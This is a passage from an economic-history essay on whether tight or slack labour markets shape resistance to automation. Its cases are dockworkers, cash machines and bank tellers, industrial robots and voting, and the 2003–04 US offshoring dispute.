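| Pacific, 1972 | 6.0% (1971) | Employers keep permanent crane drivers | 36-hour guarantee |
| Britain, 1972 | About 4% | Containers continue to spread | No compulsory redundancy |
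| Rotterdam, 2016 | 6–7% | Automation goes ahead | Job guarantees into 2020 |
| Pacific, 2023 | 3.6% | Employers keep the right to automate | 32% pay rise |
| Atlantic and Gulf, 2025 | About 4% | Ban on fully automated equipment | 62% pay rise over six years |

Some of the settlements fit the idea that dockworkers win stricter limits on automation when unemployment is low. The ILWU gave up its rules when unemployment was fairly high, Rotterdam's dockworkers accepted automation in a slack market, and the strictest ban came in a tight one. But the ILWU gave up more of its rules in 1966, with unemployment at 3.8%, and could not limit automation in 2023, when unemployment was lower than during the ILA's later strike. The two American unions differed at almost every unemployment rate, so a union's own history seems to matter more than the state of the job market. The Pacific case also fits badly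 with Parker's theory of union structure, under which a union of dockworkers would be expected to resist.

Leverage better explains what dockworkers received for accepting machines. New York's guarantee rose by 30% over four years as unemployment fell from 4.5% to 3.5%. But containers were spreading in the same period, which gave the union more reason to press for a larger guarantee whatever the unemployment rate. Nine settlements are too few to separate the two effects.

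Dockworkers may be a poor test of the leverage prediction because their power depends less on the job market than most workers' power does. A labour shortage helps strikers mainly by making them hard to replace, but registration rules and union hiring halls already did that for dockworkers, even when thousands of people nearby were unemployed. Their strikes are also costly whatever the unemployment rate, since an idle ship earns nothing. Workers without those protections should gain more bargaining power from a boom than dockworkers do.

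Dockworkers had less leverage when ships could easily go elsewhere. Britain's ports lost cargo to Rotterdam and Antwerp. When Rotterdam's dockworkers defended their jobs in the 1980s, they kept their strikes short enough to avoid serious delays, because shipping lines could divert to Antwerp. The American strike of 2024 closed ports from Maine to Texas at the same time, which left shippers with few alternatives.

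## Cash machines and bank staff, 1967 to the 2020s

Cash machines took over one of a bank teller's main tasks, yet tellers in rich countries did little to stop them. Banks installed the machines over four decades in which unemployment ranged from about 2% to more than 10%, so a strong job market cannot fully explain the weak resistance.

### A machine for Saturdays

Barclays opened its first cash machine in Enfield, north London, on 27 June 1967. Customers could withdraw up to £10 with a paper voucher. British unemployment was then about 2%. The historian Bernardo Bátiz-Lazo, writing for ATMIA, the industry's trade association, found that British and Swedish bankers commissioned the machines because labour had become expensive and unions wanted banks to close on Saturdays. At Swedish savings banks, staff rose from about 3,500 in 1962 to 6,400 in 1967, and administration costs rose from 0.85%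 to 1.19% of deposits, according to *Building Bankomat* (Bátiz-Lazo, Karlsson and Thodenius, 2009).

Scarce labour helped bring about the cash machine. It also made the machine easier for British bank staff to accept, because they wanted Saturdays off and the machine could serve customers when staff were off.

Some tellers still resented the machines. Tom Harper, who founded the trade association, said that Barclays technicians kept finding the keypads sticky because tellers had been smearing them with honey, according to Marketplace's *Happy Birthday, ATMs!* (2017). This is one anecdote, told 50 years later, and the machines were unreliable anyway. If one component failed, the whole machine shut down. Banks and their staff had a long time to adjust, as the world had fewer than 1,500 cash machines in 1970, about 40,000 in 1980 and 1 million in 2000, according to IOL.

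From 8 October 1981, members of the Irish Bank Officials' Association refused to refill cash machines as they ran empty, which RTÉ described as an escalation of a long-running dispute. Irish unemployment was around 10%, but the union does not seem to have wanted to get rid of the machines. It was putting pressure on the banks, much as the Nottinghamshire knitters had put pressure on hosiers by breaking stocking frames.

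### Who fought over the machines in the United States

Chemical Bank installed a machine on Long Island in 1969, but American banks did not buy them in large numbers until the late 1970s. The main obstacle at first was the customers, many of whom preferred to queue for a teller. Some banks gave away hamburger coupons with their cards, and some paid employees 25 to 75 cents for each customer they persuaded to use the machines, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ATM is Dead. Long Live the ATM!*

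The table shows average unemployment alongside the number of machines and branches, which come from the Federal Reserve's *Households' Access to and Use of Electronic Banking, 1989-2007*.

| Year | Unemployment | Cash machines | Bank branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 7.1% | 19,000 | 39,000 |
| 1982 | 9.7% | 36,000 | 40,000 |
| 1985 | 7.2% | 61,000 | 44,000 |
| 1990 | 5.6% | 80,000 | 51,000 |
| 1995 | 5.6% | 123,000 | 57,000 |
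| 2000 | 4.0% | 273,000 | 65,000 |
| 2007 | 4.6% | 415,000 | 79,000 |

The number of cash machines nearly doubled between 1981 and 1983, from 26,000 to 48,000, while unemployment reached its highest level since the Depression. Another 150,000 were installed during the boom of the late 1990s. There was little conflict over tellers' jobs in either period, so a slack job market was not enough to turn tellers against the machines in the early 1980s. Few American tellers belonged to a union, which may be part of the reason there was so little conflict.

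Most of the American conflict over cash machines was between banks. Many states limited where a bank could open branches, and a large bank could get round the limits if a cash machine did not count as a branch. In 1974 the federal regulator of national banks ruled that cash machines were not branches. The Independent Bankers Association of America, which represented small banks, sued and won in a federal appeals court in 1976. Another appeals court held in 1985 that a machine a bank neither owned nor rented was not a branch, and in 1996 Congress excluded cash machines from the legal definition of a branch.

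In 1996 the main card networks began to let cash machine owners charge other banks' customers for withdrawals. Customers objected, and in 1999 Santa Monica and San Francisco banned the charge. The banks sued, and federal courts blocked the bans. This was the nearest thing to a popular revolt against cash machines in the United States, and it came when unemployment was 4.2%, the lowest annual rate since 1969. The campaigners wanted cheaper withdrawals and did not raise the issue of tellers' jobs.

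### Why teller numbers held up

Tellers also had less reason to protest because their numbers grew slightly as cash machines spread. The United States had about 500,000 tellers in 1985 and 527,000 in 2002, while the number of machines rose almost sixfold, according to Econlife (2015).

In the best-known explanation, by the economist James Bessen, cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches to compete for customers. Bessen (2015) wrote in *Toil and Technology* that the number of tellers needed in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

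The figures of 20 and 13 match those in a Federal Reserve study by Hannan and Hanweck (2008), *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, which counted all branch employees, including managers and loan officers. Other writers have repeated the mistake of treating them as numbers of tellers. Dividing the national number of tellers by the Federal Reserve's count of branches gives about 11 tellers per branch in 1985 and 8 in 2002. Even these estimates are too high, because some tellers worked for savings associations and credit unions. The mistake affects the level more than the trend, since both measures fall by about a third.

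A bigger problem for Bessen's explanation is that, on his own figures, total staff fell by about 7%, as 100 urban branches with 20 staff each became 143 branches with 13 each. Many of the extra branches were also not new to their customers. Hannan and Hanweck found that commercial banks had 39% more branches in 2006 than in 1988, but the increase was only 12% once they included savings associations, whose branches were closing or passing to banks. An increase of 12% cannot offset a cut of a third in staff per branch. Tellers may have become a larger share of branch staff, or more of them may have worked part-time.

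Some of the growth in branches would have happened without cash machines. The population grew by 21% between 1988 and 2005, and real disposable income by 66%. Conversable Economist adds that many states relaxed their limits on branching in the 1980s and 1990s. In Illinois, which had restricted branches tightly, the number of bank offices rose by about 66% between 1994 and 2006.

The machines probably reduced the need for tellers, but the industry's growth hid the reduction. Total American employment rose by about 27% between 1985 and 2002. If teller jobs had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 110,000 more of them in 2002. As with telephone operators, most of the loss was constructive displacement.

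### The fall after 2010

The cash machine became a symbol of job loss in the slump that followed the financial crisis. In June 2011, with unemployment at 9.1%, President Obama cited it as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers. By then, banks had been installing the machines for about 40 years without reducing the total number of tellers. His remark fits the misplaced-blame argument, though it led to no attempt to restrict the machines.

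The number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, according to the essayist David Oks. In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026), Oks argues that cash machines replaced one task in a system that still needed branches, whereas smartphone banking removed most reasons to visit a branch. The number of commercial bank branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since 2009. The pandemic sped up the decline in teller jobs. Part of that decline is a change of title, because banks have combined the jobs of teller and adviser into a "universal banker" (Bankrate, *How bank tellers quietly disappeared from America*, 2019).

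Counts that include part-time staff show a smaller fall. The Ford School at the University of Michigan puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives 339,200 for 2025. Vice President J. D. Vance's claim that the country has more tellers than when the cash machine was invented is therefore roughly right by headcount, although Oks calls it wrong. The claim is misleading about the trend, however. In 2017 the Bureau expected the number of tellers to fall by 8% by 2026, from about 503,000, but by 2025 it had fallen by about a third.

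This fall has produced almost no organized resistance either, whether unemployment was above 9%, as in 2010, or below 4%, as in 2022. Turnover is probably a large part of the reason. The Bureau expects the number of tellers to fall by 44,700 between 2025 and 2035, or about 4,500 a year, but still expects 26,800 openings a year as people retire or change occupation. Banks can usually reduce teller numbers by waiting for some to leave. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* found that job postings for tellers had dropped by almost two-thirds since 2010, while employment had fallen much less. The young people without a degree who lose this way into office work have no bank job to defend.

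### When British banks began to cut

British bank staff are a better test than American tellers because they had unions and could strike. Their employers were also growing while cash machines spread. According to Wallace (1995), in *Safe at the bank?*, employment at Barclays rose by more than a quarter in the decade to 1988, when it peaked at 87,000. The trustee savings banks, which merged to form TSB, grew from 17,070 staff in 1980 to 43,640 in 1989, partly through takeovers. British unemployment was above 10% from 1982 to 1987, yet the machines caused no major dispute. Bátiz-Lazo (2018), in *ATM Time Series, 1967-2017*, found that British banks cut staff only long after they adopted the machines, as Bessen had found for the United States.

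Conflict began when the banks started to shrink. In January 1993, with unemployment again above 10%, TSB staff struck over 1,000 job losses, some of which their union feared would be compulsory. *Strike closes half TSB branches* (Vaughan, 1993) reports the union's claim that the strike closed about half of the bank's 1,400 branches. A union spokesman called it the most effective industrial action in banking since the 1960s, which indicates that the industry had seen little conflict while cash machines were being introduced.

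Barclays staff held their first national strike on 30 May 1995. Their unions had asked for a 5% pay rise and the bank had imposed 2.75%, in a year when it planned 3,000 job cuts, according to the left-wing Weekly Worker's *Barclays strike* (1995). The bank said about 200 branches closed (Smith, BBC Ceefax, 1995), while one of the unions counted about 400 (Kent, *Bankworkers shut down Barclays*, 1995). Barclays had threatened to act against strikers but later said it would not punish them.

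Wallace thought the strike was about pay on the surface but really about the future of bank work. Barclays had closed a fifth of its branches in five years, and its chief executive believed automated credit rating was cheaper and more accurate than staff judgement. Telephone banks were also taking customers without opening branches. Cash machines were one part of this change, and neither strike was an attempt to remove them.

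National unemployment does not explain the timing of the Barclays strike. The rate was about 8.6% both in 1988, when Barclays had more staff than ever, and in 1995, when they went on strike. The difference was that Barclays had stopped hiring and started cutting. Clerks' prospects depended on demand within banking, which rose through a national slump in the 1980s and fell through the recovery of the mid-1990s. The TSB strike fits the claim about timing better, since people who feared compulsory redundancy in January 1993 would have been looking for work in one of the worst job markets since the war. Even so, growth in customer service and support jobs absorbed much of the loss in British banking during the 1990s, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions. That may have kept the disputes short.

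### India's bank unions

Unions in India did slow the adoption of computers. In 1969 the government nationalized the main private banks and set up a committee on automation and employment. The committee, chaired by V. M. Dandekar, reported in 1972 and recommended requiring employers to obtain labour's formal agreement before introducing computers. According to Founding Fuel's *As debate rages over AI displacing jobs, history offers some insights*, a parliamentary committee accepted in the mid-1970s that computers would raise productivity in the long run, but thought them harmful in a country with large-scale unemployment. Banks made little progress with computers for the rest of the decade.

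The banks' association and the unions then negotiated national settlements, signed from 1983, on which kinds of machine banks could install and where. The unions still declared 1984 an "anti-computerisation" year. A committee that the central bank appointed that year, under C. Rangarajan, recommended computers for back-office work but avoided the word. Its official subject was "mechanisation", and it called the computers "Advanced Ledger Posting Machines". By 1988 a second committee under Rangarajan could put "computerisation" in its title, and it proposed a trial network of cash machines in Bombay.

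India had not run short of workers in those four years. But the public began to want computers, because the first bank computers had raised productivity without eliminating jobs and, from 1986, computerized railway booking saved passengers from taking a day off work to buy a ticket.

India fits the claim that a slack labour market strengthens resistance, since unemployment was an explicit reason for the limits. But unemployment alone was not enough to produce strong resistance. American tellers also faced a weak job market in 1982, but they had no say over the machines, while Indian bank staff had strong unions, a government employer and a policy that required their consent. Their opposition softened once they saw that their own jobs were safe, even though jobs outside the banks were still scarce. Around 2014 a federation of nine Indian bank unions again asked banks to slow the spread of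 cash machines, partly because of the cost of guarding them around the clock.

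## Industrial robots in factories and elections, 1967 to the 2020s

India's bank unions resisted computers in a country with too few jobs. Japan, by contrast, was short of workers in the late 1960s, and its unions accepted industrial robots with little protest. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine, often a mechanical arm, that can weld, paint or assemble parts without an operator. Japanese factories were using them about 20 years before they became widespread in other rich countries. When robots spread in western Europe and the United States, the clearest signs of a backlash appeared in election results.

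### Robots for jobs nobody wanted

The American company Unimation built the first industrial robots, and General Motors was an early customer. In 1966 Unimation's co-founder, Joseph Engelberger, gave a lecture in Tokyo to about 700 executives, who asked questions for two hours, according to Kawasaki Robotics' *The Day Industrial Robots Were Introduced in Japan*. Japanese unemployment was then a little over 1%. Kawasaki Aircraft began negotiating with Unimation in 1967 and in 1968 set up an office to produce robots in Japan.

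One large Japanese car maker bought its first robots in 1971 and had 730 ten years later, nine in ten of them for welding. It wanted them mainly for heavy, dangerous and monotonous jobs that few people would take during the boom. A welding robot cost about 12 million yen and did the work of 0.7 people per shift, or 1.4 over the plant's two shifts. A welder earned about 5 million yen a year, so the robot saved about 7 million yen a year and paid for itself in less than two years.

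In theory the 730 robots replaced 1,022 workers, or 1.8% of the company's staff. Robots cut the workforce in the body shops by 4%, but about as many people retired, so few if any workers had to move. Between 1970 and 1980 the company's output rose by 186% and its productivity by 139%, which implies that it needed about 20% more labour despite the robots.

### Scarce labour or secure jobs

The car maker's experience fits the claim about timing, but other conditions besides the labour shortage also kept workers calm. Large Japanese firms hired school-leavers into entry-level jobs and expected to keep them until retirement, and the courts made dismissal difficult. Unions were also organized company by company. The car maker's union had cooperated with management since militant left-wing unionism collapsed in 1953, and even the section chiefs who negotiated with shop stewards were union members.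 Parker's theory of union structure predicts that such a union will accept a machine that threatens only some of its members.

The oil crisis of 1973–74 helps to separate the effects of labour scarcity from those of job security, because it ended the labour shortage while robots kept spreading. The car maker added most of its robots in the second half of the 1970s, and Japan's total stock rose fastest in the 1980s. Major firms responded to the crisis by cutting overtime, laying off temporary workers, leaving vacancies unfilled and moving regular staff to other plants or related companies. Some paid people to leave, and more than 10,000 workers left Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in the years after the crisis. Most regular workers kept their job security, while much of the hardship fell on temporary staff and young people looking for a first job.

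This suggests that job security mattered more than scarce labour after the boom ended. But this is a mild test, because Japanese unemployment stayed below 3% until the 1990s. Security also depended on growth, since only an expanding firm could promise everyone a job and a promotion.

Labour shortages helped workers differently in Japan than in the English parishes near factory towns, where displaced labourers could leave for other work. Large Japanese firms hired regular workers only into entry-level jobs, so a 45-year-old welder who left would have lost most of his seniority however many vacancies there were. The shortage seems to have helped him mainly because his employer bought robots for jobs it could not fill and had good reason to keep its existing workers.

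There is more direct evidence from German factories that labour scarcity and institutions can each protect workers' jobs. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025) links workers' employment records to data on robot adoption in individual plants. It finds that works councils, which staff elect to represent them within a plant, lowered the risk that workers would lose or leave their jobs when robots arrived. Employers want to keep experienced workers anyway when replacements are scarce and expensive, so a works council should make the most difference in a slack labour market.

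### Why Japanese attitudes changed

By the mid-1980s the Japanese had become more worried about new technology. In *The impact of microelectronics on employment* (1985), the US Labor Department economist Robert Bednarzik attributed the change to a somewhat weaker economy and to the technology's spread from large firms to small ones and from manufacturing to services.

The first reason fits the claim, but unemployment rose only slightly, from 2.0% in 1980 to 2.7% in 1984, and was still low by American standards. The second reason may have mattered more, because a small firm with one plant has nowhere to transfer a worker whose job has gone. Bednarzik cited no opinion poll, so it is hard to tell how many people had changed their minds, or why.

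He also described a Japanese labour ministry survey from November 1982, which covered about 10,000 manufacturers with 100 or more employees. Some 59% used microelectronic equipment, a category that includes robots and computer-controlled machines. Of these, 31% had fewer production workers than in the year before the equipment arrived, and only 5% had more. Yet just 0.4% had dismissed anyone or asked for voluntary retirements. Large firms that changed their recruitment were about twice as likely to cut it as to increase it. Much of the displacement was therefore again constructive.

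Job security was a major concern for workers in 13% of the firms, compared with 64% for training. It came up more often in large firms (17%) than in small ones (12%), the opposite of what one would expect if the spread to small firms was causing the alarm. But the survey did not cover services or the smallest factories, and it was done before much of the change in attitudes.

In 1982 the car workers' federation asked the car maker for a written agreement on new technology. It did not ask for fewer robots. It wanted advance consultation, retraining, a fair share of the gains, and a promise that robots would not lead to layoffs, demotions or pay cuts, since growth could no longer be relied on to prevent them. The federation argued that it was only writing down what the company already did. Management had misgivings but signed an agreement based largely on the federation's terms in March 1983.

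### Jobs gained in Japan and lost in the United States

Japanese workers may also have had less reason to resist robots. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) estimated that one extra robot per 1,000 workers raised employment in a Japanese commuting zone (an area within which people travel to work) by 2.2% between 1978 and 2017. They compare this with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimate that the same increase reduced employment by 1.6% in the United States.

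Bessen's argument about cash machines and bank branches can also apply to robots. With robots, a factory needs fewer people for each car, but each car is cheaper to produce, so the factory may sell enough cars to need more people overall.

To measure the balance, Adachi and colleagues used the prices of robots built for different tasks. Welding robots became much cheaper over the period and assembly robots less so. The car industry relied heavily on welding robots, whereas electronics firms mostly bought assembly robots, so the effective price of a robot fell further for car makers. Comparing industries in this way, the researchers found that a 1% fall in price led to 1.54% more robots and 0.44% more jobs. The result held when they left out the car and electrical machinery industries, whose demand might have influenced prices.

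In *Robots and Employment*, the earlier version of the study, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2020) attributed the gap with the United States to differences in country and period, and above all to exports. Japan's car and electronics makers sold much of their output abroad, so lower costs brought in more orders. Hours per worker fell as employment rose, so some of the gain in employment came from sharing work among more people.

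The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size, which is doubtful. Taken literally, the Japanese estimate means 22 extra jobs per robot, which seems too many for the robot alone to have created. Other improvements in the same industries may have coincided with the fall in robot prices. The American figure would mean 16 jobs lost per robot, but *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) summarizes the same American research as finding a loss of about six local jobs.

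The European results fall between these two cases. In Germany, robots reduced factory employment and fewer factory jobs were open to young people, but service jobs made up for the loss. *Does robotization affect job quality?* found that robots had no significant effect on the overall employment rate of European regions between 1995 and 2005.

These differences complicate any comparison of unemployment rates. If robots added jobs in Japan, low unemployment there cannot fully explain the lack of resistance.

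Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, note that most losses of routine jobs in the United States have happened in recessions, with further losses in the slump that began in late 2007. In recoveries since the 1980s, output has grown again but those jobs have not returned. A technology that employers adopt gradually can therefore displace people in bursts, when few other employers are hiring.

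### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied how individuals voted in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job was a poor measure of how strongly robots had affected them. A man who had lost a factory job to a robot and now drove a van would look unaffected, as would a young person who might have joined the factory if it had still been hiring.

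The researchers therefore asked what job each person would probably have had before robots spread. They used employment patterns from that earlier period to estimate how likely someone of a given age, sex, education and region was to work in each occupation. They combined those probabilities with a score for how easily machines could do each occupation, and with the pace of robot adoption in the country that year. In simplified form:

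exposure of a person = (*p*₁·*a*₁ + *p*₂·*a*₂ + …) × *r*

where *p*₁ is the chance of working in occupation 1, *a*₁ is that occupation's automation score and *r* is the national pace of adoption. Suppose, as an invented example, that factory work scores 0.8 and all other work scores 0.2. In a car-making region, a man who left school early might have had a 50% chance of factory work, which gives a sum of 0.5. A graduate in the same region might have had a 10% chance, which gives 0.26. The man is almost twice as exposed, whatever either of them does now.

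Voters at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than voters at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. Average support for these parties was only about 5%, so the difference is large. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for attitudes to immigration, traditional values, fear of losing status and globalization. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy.

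These voters may have been reacting to automation without demanding limits on it. According to the 2019 study by Anelli and colleagues, economic nationalist platforms combine trade protection with proposals to tax companies that adopt robots. But much of their appeal is a general promise to protect workers and take back control of the country.

### The American election of 2016

Frey and colleagues asked whether robots had helped to elect Donald Trump. They compared a shift-share measure of the growth in robot use in 722 commuting zones between 2011 and 2015 with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote in 3,108 counties between 2012 and 2016.

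Without controls, one extra robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a gain of 2.0 points for the Republicans. The gain shrank to 0.5 points after controls for unemployment, population, education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states. Local shocks could still have affected both robots and votes. Using an instrument to address this, which predicted exposure from each area's industries in 1980, raised the estimate to 1.3 points. A second instrument, based on robot adoption in Europe, was too weak to be useful with all the controls included (F-statistic of 1.0).

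The best-known result is that, on the 1.3-point estimate, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if robot use had grown 95% less. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the 0.5-point estimate, assuming that the shift in each state is proportional to the estimate.

| | Actual Trump margin | 95% less robot growth, 1.3-point estimate | 95% less robot growth, 0.5-point estimate |
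|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | +0.22 | −3.75 | −1.43 |
| Wisconsin | +0.76 | −0.26 | +0.34 |
| Pennsylvania | +0.72 | −0.01 | +0.42 |
| Trump's electoral votes | 306 | 260 | 290 |

With the smaller estimate, Trump loses only Michigan and still wins the election. With the larger one, 1.31, Clinton wins Pennsylvania by 0.01 points, and she would have lost it had the estimate been 1.28. The margin of error around 1.31 runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.1. Robots may well have increased Trump's vote, but the evidence that they decided the election is much weaker.

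Trump may also have won votes in these places by campaigning there. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, found that he made more visits late in the campaign to areas with greater robot exposure, while Clinton did not. Frey and colleagues' estimate would include any votes those visits won. Trump barely mentioned technology in the campaign, and his promises to bring back factory and mining jobs only implied restrictions on automation.

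The political scientist Diana Mutz challenged economic explanations of the 2016 vote in general, arguing in 2018 that perceived threats to status, not economic hardship, explained support for Trump. Agnolin (2025), in *Essays on the Material Origins of Political Change*, re-examined her data with Colantone and Stanig. People who felt better off were less likely to support Trump, but this link disappeared once the analysis controlled for views on immigration. The three researchers argue that those views partly result from people's economic situation. If so, controlling for them removes part of the economic effect, and nobody can neatly divide the vote into economic and cultural shares.

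### Did unemployment change the effect?

None of these voting studies estimates *d*, the amount by which labour-market tightness changes the effect of adoption. Frey and colleagues controlled for each area's initial unemployment rate, which removes any direct effect of slack on the vote, but they did not test whether robots changed more votes where unemployment was high. Their data would allow this test, which only requires adding the product of each area's robot exposure and unemployment rate to the analysis. Comparing booms with slumps would require the same calculation for every presidential election since the 1990s.

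The national timing does not support the claim. Employers installed the robots while unemployment fell from 8.9% in 2011 to 5.3% in 2015, and the swing came in an election held when it was below 5%. In a Pew Research Center survey the following year, which Frey and colleagues cite, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines. However, some areas with many robots may have had slack job markets, and some voters may have been reacting to losses from the previous recession.

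Anelli and colleagues had better data for a test, because their 13 countries went through both a boom and a financial crisis, but their main result is an average over the whole period. The EU Labour Force Survey, which they used to measure exposure, also records regional unemployment every year, so researchers could check whether the effect grew as local job markets weakened. They would have to account for which parties were on the ballot, because Spain had no successful radical-right party until the end of the 2010s, even though its unemployment rate rose from about 8% in 2007 to 26% in 2013.

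Petrova and colleagues divided their areas by the share of jobs in manufacturing. In areas with a large share, greater robot exposure was associated with slightly more conservative voting by members of the House of Representatives, while areas with a small share showed no clear shift. This suggests that the kind of work people do matters, but it does not show whether the tightness of the job market does, because an area can have many factories and a tight job market at once.

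In Austria, the far right grew even as overall employment rose. Bekhtiar (2025) compares the two trends. Between 1975 and 2020, the share of the population with a manufacturing job fell from 16.9% to 10.8%, while the share with any job rose from 56.8% to 66.1%. These trends do not isolate the effect of robots.

In West Germany, by contrast, counties where technology advanced faster had slightly more jobs overall, and their voters moved towards socially progressive parties. Robots had almost no separate effect on the vote once researchers allowed for investment in computers. The political effect of automation may therefore depend on whether displaced workers can find new work in their region, which is close to the claim about timing. The West German pattern could also reflect the skills of the people who move to growing regions.

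### From strikes to votes

The 2019 study by Anelli and colleagues found that automation brought no gain for the left and, if anything, losses for its mainstream parties, even though workers who lose out to machines might be expected to support parties that promise to redistribute income. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said that he suspected the decline of unions was part of the reason and that his team was collecting data to find out.

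*Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. No comparable regional figures on union membership existed, so the researchers produced their own. They used the European Social Survey to estimate how likely each type of person was to belong to a union, then used census data to count how many people of each type lived in each region.

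Union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, fell more in regions more exposed to robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a measure of how much regions typically differ, reduced density by about a third of a standard deviation. Density fell because employment moved from industries such as car-making to less unionized work such as logistics and personal care. There was no clear decline within the industries that adopted robots.

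That shift could move resistance from the workplace to elections. A car worker who takes a warehouse job loses the union and the assembly line that a strike could have stopped, but can still protest alone by voting. Unions also encourage members to see economic change as a conflict over pay and redistribution, and they have long connected manual workers to centre-left parties. Research that Agnolin and colleagues cite found that workers outside unions were more likely to choose a party for its cultural positions.

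A tight labour market might speed up this process. When service firms are hiring, displaced factory workers find new jobs sooner and lose less money, but they also leave the union sooner. Low unemployment could therefore reduce strikes over machines without reducing the votes that follow. No study has tested this, and the finding about unions is contested. Across 18 European countries and the United States, automation had no significant negative effect on union membership from 2002 to 2018.

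Strong unions do not protect everyone either. In *Robots and unions*, Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2023) studied 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. Where union density was higher, an increase in robots went with larger falls in industrial employment among young people and workers with little schooling. Many of them may never have had a factory job to lose, much like the American workers of 1960 who were never hired. They are also less likely to see people like themselves on the ballot. Agnolin found that in American areas with more robots, fewer candidates came from the occupations that automation had affected most.

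## Offshoring and import competition, 2000 to 2020

In 2016 Trump talked constantly about trade, which can displace workers just as machines do. A company that wants a smaller payroll can buy machines or move the work to a country with lower wages. *Offshoring of Services* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, defines offshoring as replacing domestically produced goods or services with ones produced abroad. Import competition has much the same effect, except that a foreign rival takes the sales and the employer then cuts staff. In all three cases the displaced worker has to find another job, and how hard that is depends on the job market.

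When jobs are lost to trade rather than machines, voters can blame a foreign country, and governments can respond with familiar tools such as tariffs. Under American law, factory workers who lost their jobs to trade could get longer unemployment benefits and subsidized retraining through Trade Adjustment Assistance, while those who lost them to machines had only the general programmes. If a tight job market calms people mainly by giving them other work, it should reduce the backlash against trade as well as automation.

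### The dispute of 2003 and 2004

American output began to grow again in late 2001 but employment did not, a pattern known as a jobless recovery. According to Mankiw and Swagel's *The Politics and Economics of Offshore Outsourcing* (2006), employers had cut about 2 million jobs in roughly a year, and steady hiring returned only around March 2004. Unemployment peaked at 6.3% in June 2003.

Four large newspapers mentioned outsourcing about 20 times a month in 2002 and early 2003, and about 50 times a month by the end of 2003. It became a national controversy when Gregory Mankiw, President Bush's chief economic adviser, told reporters on 9 February 2004 that outsourcing was probably good for the economy in the long run. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Supports Shift of Jobs Overseas* (2004) gave opponents their slogan. Within two days the Republican speaker of the House had rebuked Mankiw, and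 another Republican congressman had called for his resignation. The four newspapers mentioned outsourcing more than 1,000 times in 2004, and interest fell after the November election.

Many of the threatened jobs were in offices, call centres and software firms. A senator's speech, published on the government site govinfo, described Myra Bronstein, who was looking for work after the internet boom collapsed. The senator also cited a survey in which almost one in five information technology workers reported losing a job after training a foreign worker. But offshoring caused only a small part of the slump. The industry's trade association estimated that 104,000 technology jobs went abroad in 2003, about a twentieth of the 2 million jobs lost earlier. The association opposed restrictions and had reason to choose a low number. Mankiw and Swagel, who had both worked for Bush and also had a side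 in the dispute, attribute the weak job market mainly to falling investment and exports. As with machines in the 1930s, people probably blamed offshoring for more of the job losses than it caused.

Congress first restricted offshoring in federal contracting. A January 2004 spending law required contractors who took over work from federal employees to do it in the United States, unless those employees had already been doing it abroad. The limit covered only that year's funds. In March the Senate voted 70 to 26 for a broader, permanent ban proposed by Christopher Dodd of Connecticut. Government Executive's *Senate approves restrictions on offshore outsourcing* (2004) reports that the ban also covered ordinary purchases by most civilian agencies, with exceptions for defence, homeland security and intelligence. Republicans cast all 26 votes against it, but 25 other Republicans voted for it, according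 to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 32*.

Negotiators from the two chambers removed the ban from the final bill in October (Government Executive, *Congress drops measure limiting offshore outsourcing*, 2004). Unemployment had fallen only to about 5.5%, so the recovery alone cannot explain the defeat. Contractors had lobbied against the ban, and critics said there was little evidence that federal workers were losing jobs to offshoring. By February 2006 Congress had passed no law directly regulating offshore outsourcing, according to *Offshore Outsourcing* (2006), a guide by the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels.

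The states were more active. Officials had discovered that contractors were using workers in India and Mexico to answer calls about food stamps. New Jersey spent nearly $1 million to bring its call centres home, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States stung by work sent overseas* (2004). The governor of Indiana cancelled a $15.2 million contract with an Indian company to upgrade computers at the agency that helped unemployed people find jobs, although the company's bid was about $8 million below the next lowest.

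*The Offshoring of American Government* (Zuckerman 2008) cites counts of state bills on offshoring from the National Foundation for American Policy, a think tank that criticized the bills. Only four legislatures were considering such bills in December 2003. Legislators introduced more than 200 during 2004, of which five became law, and about 190 more in 2005 and 2006, of which ten became law. Three of those ten only set up commissions to study the subject. Unemployment averaged 5.5% in 2004 and 4.6% in 2006. The surge in bills began about half a year after unemployment peaked, when the legislatures met in an election year, and more laws passed once the job market had improved.

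New Jersey's ban on performing state contracts abroad, one of the strictest of these laws, took effect in 2005, years after the call centre had moved. Tennessee's law of 2004 allowed officials to prefer companies that used American workers, but they had not used it by mid-2007. Other proposals failed for reasons unrelated to the job market. The governors of Massachusetts and Maryland vetoed bills they considered bad for taxpayers and business, and the National Foundation for American Policy (2004) warned that limits on foreign contractors could provoke retaliation. Nearly all the laws that passed covered public contracts and, as in the Depression, left private employers free to do as they liked.

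### Chinese imports and the vote

Manufacturing suffered a larger shock in the same years. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its exports to rich countries grew rapidly. The table uses annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

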